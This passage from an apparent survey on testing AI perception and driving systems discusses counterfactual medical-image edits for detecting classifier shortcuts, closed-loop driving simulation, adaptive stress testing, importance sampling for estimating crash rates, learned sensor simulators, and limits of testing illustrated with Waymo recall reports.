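Medical images need an editor that changes very little. Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (*RadEdit*, 2023) trained a diffusion model on 487,680 chest X-rays and used it to test for shortcuts, which are features that accompany a disease in the training data but are not part of the disease. One example is the chest drain, a tube for treating a collapsed lung. In one collection of X-rays, only 1% of images show a drain without a collapsed lung, so a classifier can score well by detecting drains.

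To expose this, the tester has to remove the collapsed lung and keep the drain. A text instruction alone isn't enough. The diffusion model learned from similar data, so when an earlier editing method removed the collapsed lung, the drain disappeared with it. The generator had the same bias as the classifier, and the edited image would have hidden the fault. RadEdit prevents this with two masks. The edit mask marks where the text instruction applies, and the keep mask marks what must not change. After each step of noise removal, the program restores the protected area:

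x ← m ⊙ x_original + (1 − m) ⊙ x_edited

Here m is 1 inside the keep mask and 0 elsewhere, and x_original is the original image with that step's level of noise added. The program can slightly adjust the area outside both masks, which avoids visible seams.

The team produced 628 images with a drain and no collapsed lung, while the real test set had 16 such images. In a second experiment, they removed the signs of COVID-19 from 2,774 X-rays. The classifier in that experiment was trained on data in which all the positive cases came from one source and all the negative cases from another, so it could tell them apart by hospital markings. In both experiments, they also tested a control classifier whose training made the shortcut less useful.

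| Classifier | Accuracy on real test images | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, biased training | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Collapsed lung, control | 93.7% | 81.7% |
| COVID-19, biased training | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19, control | 74.4% | 76.0% |

The controls make these results convincing. If the edits had left the disease in place or added disease-like artefacts, the control classifiers should have failed as well. The COVID-19 control did no worse on edited images. The collapsed-lung control lost 12 points, which Pérez-García and colleagues attribute to some remaining reliance on drains, though imperfect edits could also contribute. Aggregate accuracy would have favoured the biased COVID-19 classifier, which beat the control by 25 points on the real test set.

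A third experiment, on software that outlines the lungs, gives less clear evidence. The team added pacemakers to X-rays of healthy lungs and scored the overlap between the software's outline and the correct one from 0 to 100. The score fell from 97.4 to 85.0 for a model trained mostly on healthy patients, and from 95.5 to 87.3 for the control. The control's drop was two thirds as large, so only about four points of the first model's drop are specific to its training.

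Earlier researchers had found both shortcuts in real data, which makes the results more credible but also means that *RadEdit* confirmed known failures and didn't discover new ones. The tester has to suspect that the model relies on the drain before drawing a mask around it.

The study's filter has a weakness of its own. A program compares how the image changed with how the description changed:

S = (ΔI · ΔT) / (‖ΔI‖ ‖ΔT‖)

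ΔI and ΔT are the changes in the numerical codes that the model BioViL-T assigns to the image and the text. S is 1 if they point in the same direction, and the team discarded images that scored below 0.2. But the image editor also uses BioViL-T's text encoder to process its instructions. If that encoder misrepresents a disease, the editor may draw it wrongly and the image may still pass the filter. The team warns that the filter may be biased and can't detect the artefacts that two earlier editing methods left.

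### X-rays and mammograms from another scanner

Stammel and colleagues designed their 2026 study to measure whether the drop in performance on synthetic images matches the drop on real ones across many models, which none of the studies so far had done. They used two public collections, PadChest with more than 160,000 chest X-rays and EMBED with more than 290,000 mammograms. They trained classifiers on images from one scanner, then tested them on real images from another scanner and on images edited to imitate that other scanner.

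Their editor is a deep structural causal model. The researchers first state which attributes affect the image. Here these were the scanner and, for X-rays, the patient's recorded sex, and they assumed that neither affects the other. A neural network then learns to separate the effect of these attributes from everything else in the image. To make a counterfactual, the program takes three steps:

1. It encodes the image, given its real scanner, into numbers that should capture the patient's anatomy.
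2. It replaces the scanner's name with another.
3. It decodes the same numbers into a new image.

The team trained three types of classifier (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer) with three seeds each. The X-ray classifiers detected pneumonia. The team trained nine on images from Philips scanners and nine on images from IDC scanners, then tested each group on images from the other manufacturer's scanners. The mammography classifiers sorted images into four levels of breast density. The team trained nine of them on images from one scanner and tested them on images from three others.

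A classifier can also do worse on a new scanner because the patients there are older or more often ill. The team therefore sampled real X-rays from the new scanner to match the original test set's shares of age groups and pneumonia cases, and did the same for density levels in mammography. This left few positive cases, with 121 pneumonia X-rays among the 6,179 in the test set for Philips scanners.

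For comparison, they applied five simple changes to the original test images: gamma, contrast, brightness, sharpness and blur. The table compares the counterfactual images with the best of these changes. Each observation pairs one classifier's change in performance on synthetic images with its change on real ones.

| Shift | Observations | Counterfactuals: r | Counterfactuals: τ | Counterfactuals: same direction | Best simple change: r | Best simple change: τ |
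|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray scanner | 18 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Recorded sex | 18 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 83% | about 0.47 | at most 0.36 |
| Scanner and sex together | 36 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 100% | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Mammography scanner | 27 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 96% | lower | lower |

### Correlation, direction and size

The columns measure different things. The Pearson correlation r is 1 if the synthetic and real changes lie on a rising straight line, whatever its slope and intercept. Kendall's τ uses only the order. It is the share of observation pairs that the synthetic test puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. Agreement in direction is how often both changes are losses or both are gains. Stammel and colleagues measure agreement in size with the mean absolute error, the average gap between the synthetic change and the real one.

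A test can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose that classifiers A, B and C lose 2, 4 and 6 points on a new scanner, and that three synthetic tests try to predict this:

| | A | B | C | r | Same direction | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real change | −2 | −4 | −6 | | | |
| Test that halves every loss | −1 | −2 | −3 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 2.0 |
| Test that is 5 points too optimistic | +3 | +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 of 3 | 5.0 |
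| Test that reverses the ranking | −6 | −4 | −2 | −1 | 3 of 3 | 2.7 |

A hospital choosing between classifiers needs them ranked correctly. Once it has chosen one, it needs to know how much that classifier's performance drops, because a drop of two points may be acceptable while a drop of ten is not.

For X-ray scanners, the correlation of 0.93 overstates how well the test compares classifiers. Performance fell on Philips images and rose on IDC images, so the observations form two well-separated clusters, which give a high correlation even if there is no relationship within either one. The value of τ suggests that this happened here. The 18 observations make 153 pairs, 81 of which compare results from different scanners. A test that ordered all 81 correctly and ordered the same-scanner pairs at random would have a τ of about 81/153 = 0.53. The measured value is 0.49. The counterfactual images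 evidently predicted which scanner would reduce performance, but there is no sign that they predicted which classifier would perform best on it. For recorded sex, τ is 0.70, which is higher than separating the two groups alone could produce, so those images did carry some information about individual classifiers.

The counterfactuals predicted the size of performance changes with mixed accuracy. On Philips images, their mean absolute error was 1.7 points of average precision, compared with 4.1 for the best simple image change. On IDC images, the counterfactuals were off by 3.2 points and plain blurring by 3.1, although blurring failed to predict that performance would rise. In mammography, the counterfactuals generally underestimated the drop. The underestimate was worst on the Senographe 2000D scanner, where they were off by 3.1 points and a simple gamma correction by 3.3. Several simple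 changes came closer than the counterfactuals on the Lorad Selenia, but the counterfactuals were much closer on the Clearview (off by 0.3 points compared with 1.3).

The team tested each simple change at only one strength, so the changes might have done better at other strengths. But adjusting the strength of a blur is unlikely to imitate a scanner on which performance improves.

The number of observations also overstates the evidence. The 18 X-ray observations share classifier types, training procedures and test images, so they aren't independent, and the team gives no p-values for that reason. The evidence about scanners comes from only two makes of X-ray scanner and three target mammography scanners. No radiologist assessed the edited images. The changes in recorded sex may also have altered features that are only correlated with it in the data, such as how staff position patients.

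The editor's training data also included images from each target scanner, though none came from patients in the test sets and none had diagnoses attached. The study therefore doesn't show that the method can predict the effect of a scanner that is new to the editor. The method suits a hospital that has many images from a scanner but few confirmed diagnoses to go with them. A manufacturer about to release a new scanner would first have to collect images with it.

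## Simulated scenarios for whole driving systems

As with the patched stop signs, the share of frames a detector gets wrong isn't enough to tell whether the car will crash. Suppose a camera takes ten frames per second and the detector misses a pedestrian in ten of 50 frames, for a score of 80%. If the misses are scattered, the car will brake almost on time, but if they are the first ten frames, it will brake a second late. At 50 km/h it travels another 14 metres in that second, about the distance it needs to brake to a stop.

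Looking at the order of the misses helps, but a car that brakes late or drifts to one side would also see images that the recording doesn't contain. In closed-loop simulation, the system's own actions change what it sees next. The simulation repeats four steps many times per second:

1. The simulator calculates what the car's sensors would receive at its current position.
2. The driving software chooses how to steer, brake or accelerate.
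3. A model of the vehicle calculates where that takes the car.
4. The other road users move, ideally in response to the car.

A simulated test of a whole driving system can end in a collision, a near miss or a safe drive. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026), for example, ran each driving model once through 913 scenes in NVIDIA's simulator AlpaSim. Each run counted only until the car first collided, left the road or met another stopping rule. With one run per scene, a measured collision rate of 10% has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

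### Good predictions and good driving

Testing on a fixed recording is called open-loop testing. For driving software, it usually means comparing the path the software plans with the path the human driver took. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) describes an early experiment by Codevilla and colleagues, who tested 45 driving models in both open loop and closed loop. Even the best open-loop measures only loosely predicted how well the models drove in closed loop.

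Newer open-loop measures predict closed-loop driving better. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight driving methods on NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark, and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop one. NAVSIM's combined score, which covers safety and route progress, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop driving score. Its collision measure alone had a correlation of only 0.45, partly because most methods already scored close to the maximum. For the distance between the planned and the human path, the correlation was −0.36. The paper describes this as uncorrelated, but a negative correlation is expected because lower error should go with better driving, and eight methods are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

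*iPad* (2025) tested 20 saved versions of a driving model and found that those with better open-loop collision scores tended to drive worse in closed loop. The paper says this is likely because real drivers react to the car, while the vehicles in its open-loop test followed their recorded paths regardless. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that open-loop scores often penalise valid alternatives, such as passing a parked van a little later than the human driver did. However, Bench2Drive is itself a simulation, so none of these correlations measures agreement with real driving.

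### Object lists and rendered sensors

A closed-loop test doesn't necessarily include the vision model. Many simulators give the planner a list of the type, position and speed of every nearby road user. This is fast and tests the car's decisions, but there is no image for a patch, glare or an unusual truck to affect. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies and warn that testing a planner with idealised detections leaves the effect of realistic perception errors unknown. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, permits idealised perception in its virtual-testing procedure.

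Testers can add errors to the list at measured rates, as Wang, Luo and colleagues did with patched stop signs, but real errors also depend on the exact view. Testers can instead render camera and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser pulses) and run the car's whole perception software on it. Only this kind of test runs the vision model, but it introduces the sim-to-real gap in the sensor data.

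Running the same scenario once with a perfect object list and once with rendered sensor data helps to locate a fault. If the car crashes only with the rendered data, the cause is either the vision model or the rendering. Checking the detector on real images of similar scenes can then help to show which.

### Replayed, altered and written scenarios

The simplest source of scenarios is a recorded drive. The replayed traffic is realistic until the car under test behaves differently from the recorded car. If the test car brakes earlier, a replayed vehicle behind may hit it because that vehicle can't react. To avoid these false collisions, some simulators instead control the traffic with models trained on recorded drives to respond as drivers do.

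Testers can create new tests by altering a recorded drive. They can make a cyclist arrive half a second earlier, or rerun the drive with the car making a different decision. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, uses its simulator to test whether its software could have safely driven on in a situation where it had yielded (Waymo, 2026).

Testers can also write a scenario with adjustable parameters. For a pedestrian who walks out from behind a parked van, these might be the car's speed, the walking speed and the distance at which the pedestrian appears. Testers can then choose values by random sampling, grids or optimisation, as they would for single rendered images, except that each trial is a whole drive. Written scenarios are also easier to repeat on a test track. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite work by Fremont and colleagues, who specified scenarios in simulation and ran matching ones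 with a real vehicle.

### Traffic that tries to cause a crash

Writing scenarios by hand covers only dangers that somebody has thought of. Adversarial traffic generation instead trains the other road users to make the car crash. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, a study published in *Nature*, include an experiment of this type. A neural network controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the car. Every tenth of a second, each vehicle could change lanes or choose one of 31 accelerations. The network learned by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and repeating those that earn a reward. It received 20 points for a crash and nothing otherwise, so its objective was

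max_π E_π[20 · 1(crash)]

Here π is the network's rule for choosing manoeuvres, E_π is the average over runs that follow this rule, and 1(crash) is 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't. Maximising the average reward therefore maximises the probability of a crash. In one resulting scenario, a vehicle cut in from the right, a second changed lanes behind the car and a third accelerated. Together they encircled the car and caused a crash.

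Nothing in this objective favours behaviour that occurs on real roads. Adaptive stress testing adds that preference. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, search for the most likely path to a failure:

max ∏ₜ p(xₜ | sₜ), subject to the run ending in a failure

The disturbance xₜ is everything the tester controls at time t, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's movement, and sₜ is the state of the simulation at that time. The probability model p specifies how likely each disturbance is in that state, and ∏ₜ multiplies the probabilities for all time steps. The search uses reinforcement learning with three kinds of reward:

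- at each step before the end, log p(xₜ | sₜ), which is lower for less likely disturbances
- at the end of a run with a failure, a fixed bonus
- at the end of a run without a failure, −d, where d measures how far the run was from failing, such as the smallest gap between car and pedestrian

The −d term guides the search towards near misses before it has found any crash. If the bonus is large enough, finding a failure takes priority. After that, the search can improve its total only by making the path to the failure more likely.

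Suppose adaptive stress testing has found two crashes. In the first, an oncoming car swerves into the lane at the last moment, which has a probability of 10⁻⁸. In the second, a pedestrian steps out early (0.02) and noise hides them from the sensors for three steps (0.1 each), for a total probability of 0.02 × 0.1³ = 2 × 10⁻⁵. The adversarial traffic objective would score both crashes equally. Adaptive stress testing ranks the second higher because it is 2,000 times as likely, with a natural log probability of −10.8 compared with −18.4 for the first.

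The ranking's accuracy depends on p, which testers derive from data or expert judgement. If drivers swerve more often than the model assumes, the search will rank the wrong crash as most likely. The method also finds a single path and doesn't add up the probabilities of similar ones. A type of crash with thousands of slightly different versions may be more common overall than the type that contains the most likely path.

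Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. They had the software only as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so their search chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of choosing the disturbances directly. Replaying the same seeds reproduces a failure exactly, so developers can study it. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) transferred the method to cars, where deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network, found more likely failures than the tree search used for aircraft. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, then removed the need to run a new search for every starting position of a car and a crossing pedestrian.

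### Implausible and unavoidable crashes

Developers can reasonably object that a crash found by optimisation may depend on behaviour that never happens in real traffic, or may be one that no driver could avoid. Changing the software to handle such crashes wastes effort and could make the car worse, for instance by making it brake for every oncoming vehicle.

The likelihood term doesn't fully solve this. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that the method tends to find unavoidable failures and to repeat the same types. If a car handles ordinary situations well, its most likely remaining crash may well be one in which somebody drives into it. When they added knowledge about driving to the reward, the search found a larger and more varied set of failures. Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety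 Validation of Autonomous Systems*, address the repetition by tracking how well the search has explored each part of the space, though they tested this only in a simple grid world.

Another remedy is to restrict how the other road users behave from the start. Hao, Cui and colleagues (2024) combined adversarial training with a model of natural human driving, so that the traffic is dangerous but still resembles human driving. But recordings of normal driving contain few drunk drivers or people fleeing the police, so strict limits can exclude rare behaviour that does occur.

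A tester can check whether a crash was avoidable by giving another driver the same situation. Lee and colleagues' differential version of adaptive stress testing runs a new system and a baseline in parallel and looks for failures that only the new system has. They designed it to compare software versions, but if the baseline is a competent driver model instead, any crash it avoids was avoidable.

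A simple calculation can serve the same purpose. A car braking at 7 m/s² from 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop, so it can't stop for a pedestrian who steps out 10 metres ahead, even if it reacts instantly. From 30 km/h, it would stop in about 9 metres, including half a second to react. Whether the tester should discard this crash depends on where the scenario starts. If the car had been passing a row of parked vans at 50 km/h, the fault may be that it didn't slow down earlier, which a filter that examines only the last second would miss.

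### Turning many crashes into a crash rate

Searches like these produce crashes on purpose, so they can't measure a crash rate. A tester can instead make dangerous events more frequent by a known amount, then estimate the real rate with importance sampling, the reweighting applied to the wet nights in the first section. This takes far fewer trips than simulating ordinary traffic.

Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens on one trip in 1,000. The car crashes in 2% of these cut-ins and never otherwise, so its true crash rate is 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002, or one in 50,000 trips. The tester doesn't know this rate and simulates traffic in which half of all trips contain a dangerous cut-in.

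| Trips | Share in real traffic | Share in the test | Weight of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a dangerous cut-in | 0.1% | 50% | 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 |
| Without one | 99.9% | 50% | 0.999 / 0.5 = 1.998 |

Among 1,000 test trips, about 500 contain a cut-in and about 10 end in a crash. The estimated crash rate is 10 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.00002, which matches the true rate. The tester would have needed about 500,000 trips in ordinary simulated traffic to see ten crashes.

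If the car crashed once on a trip without a cut-in (the lower row of the table), that crash would count as much as 999 of the other crashes and raise the estimate a hundredfold. A wrong guess about which events are dangerous therefore makes the estimate unstable. If the test traffic never performs a manoeuvre that can cause a crash, the estimate leaves out the crashes it would cause, however many trips the tester runs.

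On a real trip, other drivers make many decisions. The weight of a crash is then the product of the ratios for all of them:

W = ∏ₜ P(uₜ | sₜ) / q(uₜ | sₜ)

Here uₜ is what the other vehicles do at time t, P is its probability in real traffic, and q is its probability in the test. A product of hundreds of these ratios can vary enormously between trips, so for a long time the method was hard to use for complex traffic.

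### The 2023 *Nature* study

Feng and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving almost all traffic natural. In their main experiments, a neural network set only the probability that the most critical nearby vehicle would make a dangerous manoeuvre at a given moment. They trained the network only on moments when other vehicles' behaviour could affect whether the car crashed soon afterwards. In the eight-vehicle experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps from the training data. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed in that experiment because too few of the time steps were informative.

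The researchers also found that the estimated crash rate came out too low when the network learned only from traffic that followed its own current rule, because the network never encountered the crashes that the rule missed. They solved this by collecting the training data with a separate, fixed rule that chose a dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

The basic test was a simulated 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway.

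| | Natural traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per drive, before weighting | 0.000000158 | 0.00321 |
| Drives needed for an estimate within about 30% | 190 million | 91,000 |

Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the trained traffic, but the number of drives needed fell only by a factor of 2,100 because the crashes had unequal weights. The reduction was similar for a simulated German roundabout (a factor of 2,370) and smaller for 25-kilometre trips (940).

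The weighted crash rate matched the rate in natural traffic, but only to limited precision. The team ran 234 million drives in natural traffic, which would include only about 37 crashes at the measured rate, so the two rates could have differed by a quarter without the team detecting it.

The study's largest speed-up, about 100,000 times, came from driving a real car among virtual vehicles on two tracks. The estimates reached the target precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million in natural traffic. The team replaced its detailed traffic model with a simpler one because the detailed model would still have required around 10,000 laps. The resulting crash rates therefore apply to the simplified traffic and not to real roads.

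The car also received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, so it didn't need its cameras or lidar to find them. The method covered road layout and the movements of other vehicles but not weather, and the paper describes adding such conditions as future work. Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the estimates match the traffic model on average. They built that model from large collections of real driving data, but any error in how often its simulated drivers act dangerously carries over directly into the estimated crash rate.

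### Simulators that learn to generate sensor data

The *Nature* study accelerated the behaviour of traffic, but much of the work since 2025 has gone into producing the sensor data that a vision model needs. One approach applies 3D reconstruction, as in *AdvScene*, to whole recorded drives. The images become unreliable when the car moves far from the recorded route, because the cameras never recorded what is there. The other uses a world model, a generative network that produces the next moment of video from the previous ones and the car's actions.

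In February 2026, Waymo announced a world model built on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive 3D environments. Waymo's version produces camera and lidar data. Engineers can control it with driving commands, road and traffic layouts, or text. They can also convert dashcam videos into simulations of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. Waymo's example scenes include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant on the road.

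Waymo describes the results as hyper-realistic and writes that its model stays realistic on new routes where reconstructions break down. The announcement supports this with videos but doesn't measure how closely the car's behaviour in the simulation matches its behaviour on the road. Waymo could make that comparison for ordinary streets, where it has driven nearly 200 million driverless miles, although there are hardly any real drives to compare with a simulated encounter with an elephant. A convincing image can also be incorrect. For example, when the simulated car turns into a side street that the original car passed, the model has to invent the traffic there. Outsiders have good reason to ask for such measurements, since Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that the company expects the technology to help it expand into more markets.

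*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a more controlled test of a world model. NVIDIA ran the same driving software through the same scenes twice, once with the world model and once with its older reconstruction-based simulator. It kept the traffic and vehicle physics fixed, so any consistent difference in driving comes from the sensor data. But both versions are simulated, so the comparison can't show which is closer to reality.

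### Measured agreement with real driving

Two studies from 2025 compared simulated sensor data with real drives. *SaLF* (2025) ran the same driving software on real and simulated versions of 187 highway recordings. It measured how well the detected objects matched and how far apart the two planned paths were after five seconds. It also compared the software's forecasts of other vehicles' movements with what the vehicles did. Its simulator came closer to the real results than an earlier one on all three measures. This is direct evidence about a detector's behaviour, but the test was open-loop, so small differences could not build up over time.

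*Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) compared two kinds of input for driving software in simulation. The researchers re-ran 50 recorded drives in closed loop and measured how far the simulated car strayed from the real car's path. In one version, the software received the objects that the real car had detected. In the other, it had to detect them in rendered sensor data. The simulated car strayed by a similar amount in both versions, and the researchers concluded that rendered sensors can replace the recorded detections.

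That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. The 50 drives covered following another vehicle and responding to one that cuts in, over average distances of 110 and 180 metres. Similar average drift also doesn't mean the cars took the same path, because one can drift left and the other right. A rare missed detection, which matters most for safety, might hardly change the average.

| Simulator | Evidence | Compared with real drives | Closed loop |
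|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's world model | videos | no published measurement | yes |
| *NVIDIA OmniDreams* | driving results in two simulators | no | yes |
| *SaLF* | detections, forecasts and planned paths | yes | no |
| *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* | drift from the recorded path | yes | yes |

Lambertenghi and colleagues found the same shortage across the field. They sorted the measures used in the 235 studies they reviewed into four groups: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies used measures from at least two groups, and three used all four. Better images may not change how the car behaves, but a small timing error can determine whether it stops in time for a pedestrian. They also caution that a learned simulator that matches its recordings may still be wrong once the car leaves the recorded path.

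They recommend running the same scenarios in simulation and with a physical vehicle, then reporting both kinds of disagreement. With invented figures for 100 scenarios, the result might look like this:

| | Passes in reality | Fails in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 80 | 5 |
| Fails in simulation | 10 | 5 |

The simulated and real verdicts agree in 85% of scenarios, but the simulation caught only five of the ten real failures. The five it missed could reach the road, and its ten false alarms waste engineers' time. Adding many easy scenarios would raise the agreement rate without improving the simulator, so testers should report easy scenarios separately from those in which the car narrowly passes or fails.

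## What testing cannot cover in an open world

Even with a simulator that matched reality perfectly, testers would miss some failures, because they can run only a limited number of trials and only under conditions someone thought to include.

### What a run without failures proves

If a system has a true failure rate of p, the probability that it passes n independent trials without a single failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that brings this probability down to 5%:

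(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | 3/n | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 63% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.0998% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |

The top row represents the test on the car park roof, where the team drove past each sign three times. The approximation is poor for so few trials but good for about 30 or more. A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

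The trials have to be independent, but neighbouring video frames are not. If each drive supplies m frames and failures in any two of them have correlation ρ, then n frames count as only about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent frames. For 3,000 frames from ten drives and a ρ of 0.5, that is about 20, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 14%. Because ρ can't be estimated from a test without failures, it is safer to count the ten drives as ten trials, which gives a bound of 26%.

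The bound also holds only for the mix of conditions the tester sampled. Wet roads at night made up 2% of the road images in the first section, so 3,000 images from the same mix would include about 60 of them, and the bound for wet nights alone is about 5%. All the failures allowed by the overall bound of 0.1% could occur on wet nights. If the developer then deployed the same model in a rainy city where wet nights make up 20% of driving, the failure rate could reach 0.20 × 5% = 1%, which is ten times the original bound.

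### Why a count of failures isn't a failure rate

Searches for failures in two vision systems might each find 50 in 1,000 test scenes. All of the first system's failures involve people crossing a freeway on foot at dusk, which might occur in one real scene in ten million. The second system's failures all involve parked vans in low sun, which might occur in one in a hundred. The second system is likely to fail far more often in use, despite the equal test results.

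Importance sampling can turn a count of failures into a failure rate only if the tester knows how common each scene is and how likely the search was to pick it. Feng and colleagues knew the selection probability because their program set it. In a search that learns from earlier results, that probability changes with every step, and most search tools don't record it. No such probability exists when a red-team member tests striped walls on a hunch.

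Search results can still help set a lower bound on the overall failure rate. If a search finds failures involving vans in low sun, the tester can then sample such scenes at random. If the system fails on 10% of them, and they make up 1% of real driving, the overall failure rate is at least 0.1%. It may be much higher, because the search may have missed other kinds of failure.

### Conditions that nobody put in the test

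The overall failure rate r has two parts:

r = (1 − u) · r_in + u · r_out

Here u is the share of real use under conditions the tests don't represent, r_out is the failure rate under those conditions, and r_in is the failure rate under all others. After 3,000 trials without a failure, r_in is probably no more than 0.1%. But the trials set no upper limit on r_out, so if u is 1%, the overall failure rate could be as high as 1.1%. Running ten times as many trials without a failure would lower that only to 1.01%.

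A tester can vary only the factors that somebody has named and that the generator can produce. The generator can't produce some factors that are easy to name. For example, Leclerc and colleagues found that ordinary 3D scans don't capture how shiny metal reflects light.

With enough time and money, a developer can test any condition on the list. For chains across driveways, for example, the developer can build the scenes, run them and apply the rule of three. But these tests don't cover conditions missing from the list, and nobody can find out what is missing by reading it. In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix made contact with a pickup truck that was being towed backwards. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, a filing with the US road safety regulator, describes the risk as incorrect prediction of another vehicle's motion. A renderer could produce a backwards pickup in minutes,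 but outsiders can't tell whether anyone at Waymo had asked for one before the incident.

Conditions can also combine over time, which makes them harder to list. Waymo recalled its cars in November 2026 after one followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, something briefly hid the officer, and there was a collision, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A tester could easily have listed hand signals and blocked views as separate factors, but the dangerous case depends on their order, which a test on single images can't reproduce.

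### Can generated scenes fill the gap?

Simulators trained on a company's own recordings mostly reproduce situations its cars have already encountered. Waymo argues that its world model avoids this limit because it is built on Genie 3, which was trained on a large and varied collection of videos. The model can produce scenes the fleet has never encountered, such as snow on a road lined with palm trees (The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*), and Waymo claims it can generate "virtually any scene". Generators can also add details that nobody requested, such as the nets that made Wiles and colleagues' classifier misclassify crayfish.

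But most of these scenes still start with a person typing a request. A search that relies on the generator's own additions can miss serious failures, as Wiles and colleagues' search did with Persian cats in snow. The tester also has to decide what the right response would be. A generated video of a flooded street shows the water's surface but doesn't determine its depth, and whether a car should stop depends on the depth.

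A flooded cul-de-sac was among the example scenes Waymo published in February 2026. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph speed limit detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)). The flood swept the car into a creek in San Antonio, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Crews had already pulled another empty Waymo car out of high water in the same city on 4 April.

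Waymo could generate flood scenes two months before a flood swept away one of its cars. The defect it reported concerns higher-speed roads, and a car might well pass a test in a flooded cul-de-sac but fail at 40 mph. Waymo hasn't said whether it tested its driving software on floods at that speed. The episode is a poor argument against generated scenes in general, since a flooded 40 mph road would have been no harder to request. But it does show that a developer may be able to generate a condition without having tested the version of it that matters.

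Open-ended generation makes it much easier to test conditions that testers have already identified, and it sometimes reveals one they had missed. However, it does not provide an estimate of u, the share of real driving that the tests still leave out.

### Poles, chains and school buses

Recall reports are among the best public records of what goes wrong after release. In the US, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to report it to NHTSA, even if the remedy is only a software update. The manufacturer writes the report, so the explanations below are Waymo's own. In its reports on poles, chains, school buses and floods, Waymo usually explains where in the software the fault was, but never describes the tests the software had passed before release.

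On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole in an alley while pulling over at low speed. Nobody was hurt. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo lists four conditions that had to coincide:

1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
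3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would avoid.

Perception was therefore part of the cause. The report doesn't define the damage score, but the score presumably estimates how much harm hitting the object would do. If so, the car detected the pole but misjudged it, and a test that only counts missed objects would not reveal that error.

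A synthetic test for this was possible in principle, since poles in alleys are not unusual. But if each condition held in one random scene out of ten, independently of the others, all four would coincide in one scene out of 10,000, and a tester who rendered 3,000 random scenes would have a 74% chance of missing it. Someone who had identified the four conditions could have tried all 16 combinations. That would still have been difficult because the damage score is a value inside the software, so a tester would have to vary the pole's width, material and paint until the score dropped, or override it by hand.

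NHTSA listed seven Waymo collisions with gates and chains between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo later reported nine more, the last from December 2024. None caused an injury. Waymo attributed the collisions to the way its software detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection" (ADS is the automated driving system). People outside the company can't tell from this explanation how many of the 16 were failures of vision.

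Waymo also states, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), that it had already identified such barriers as an area for improvement through its internal safety processes, and was working on updates when NHTSA began its investigation. A synthetic test that varied the chain's thickness, height and background would have been easy to specify. But the cars kept driving while the engineers worked on the problem, so more testing would have helped only if a bad result had kept the cars off roads with chains.

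The school bus failures arose mainly outside perception. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. Waymo's cars slowed down or stopped, but some then proceeded too early. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software had determined that the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle and should move. That rule had caused no trouble until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do.

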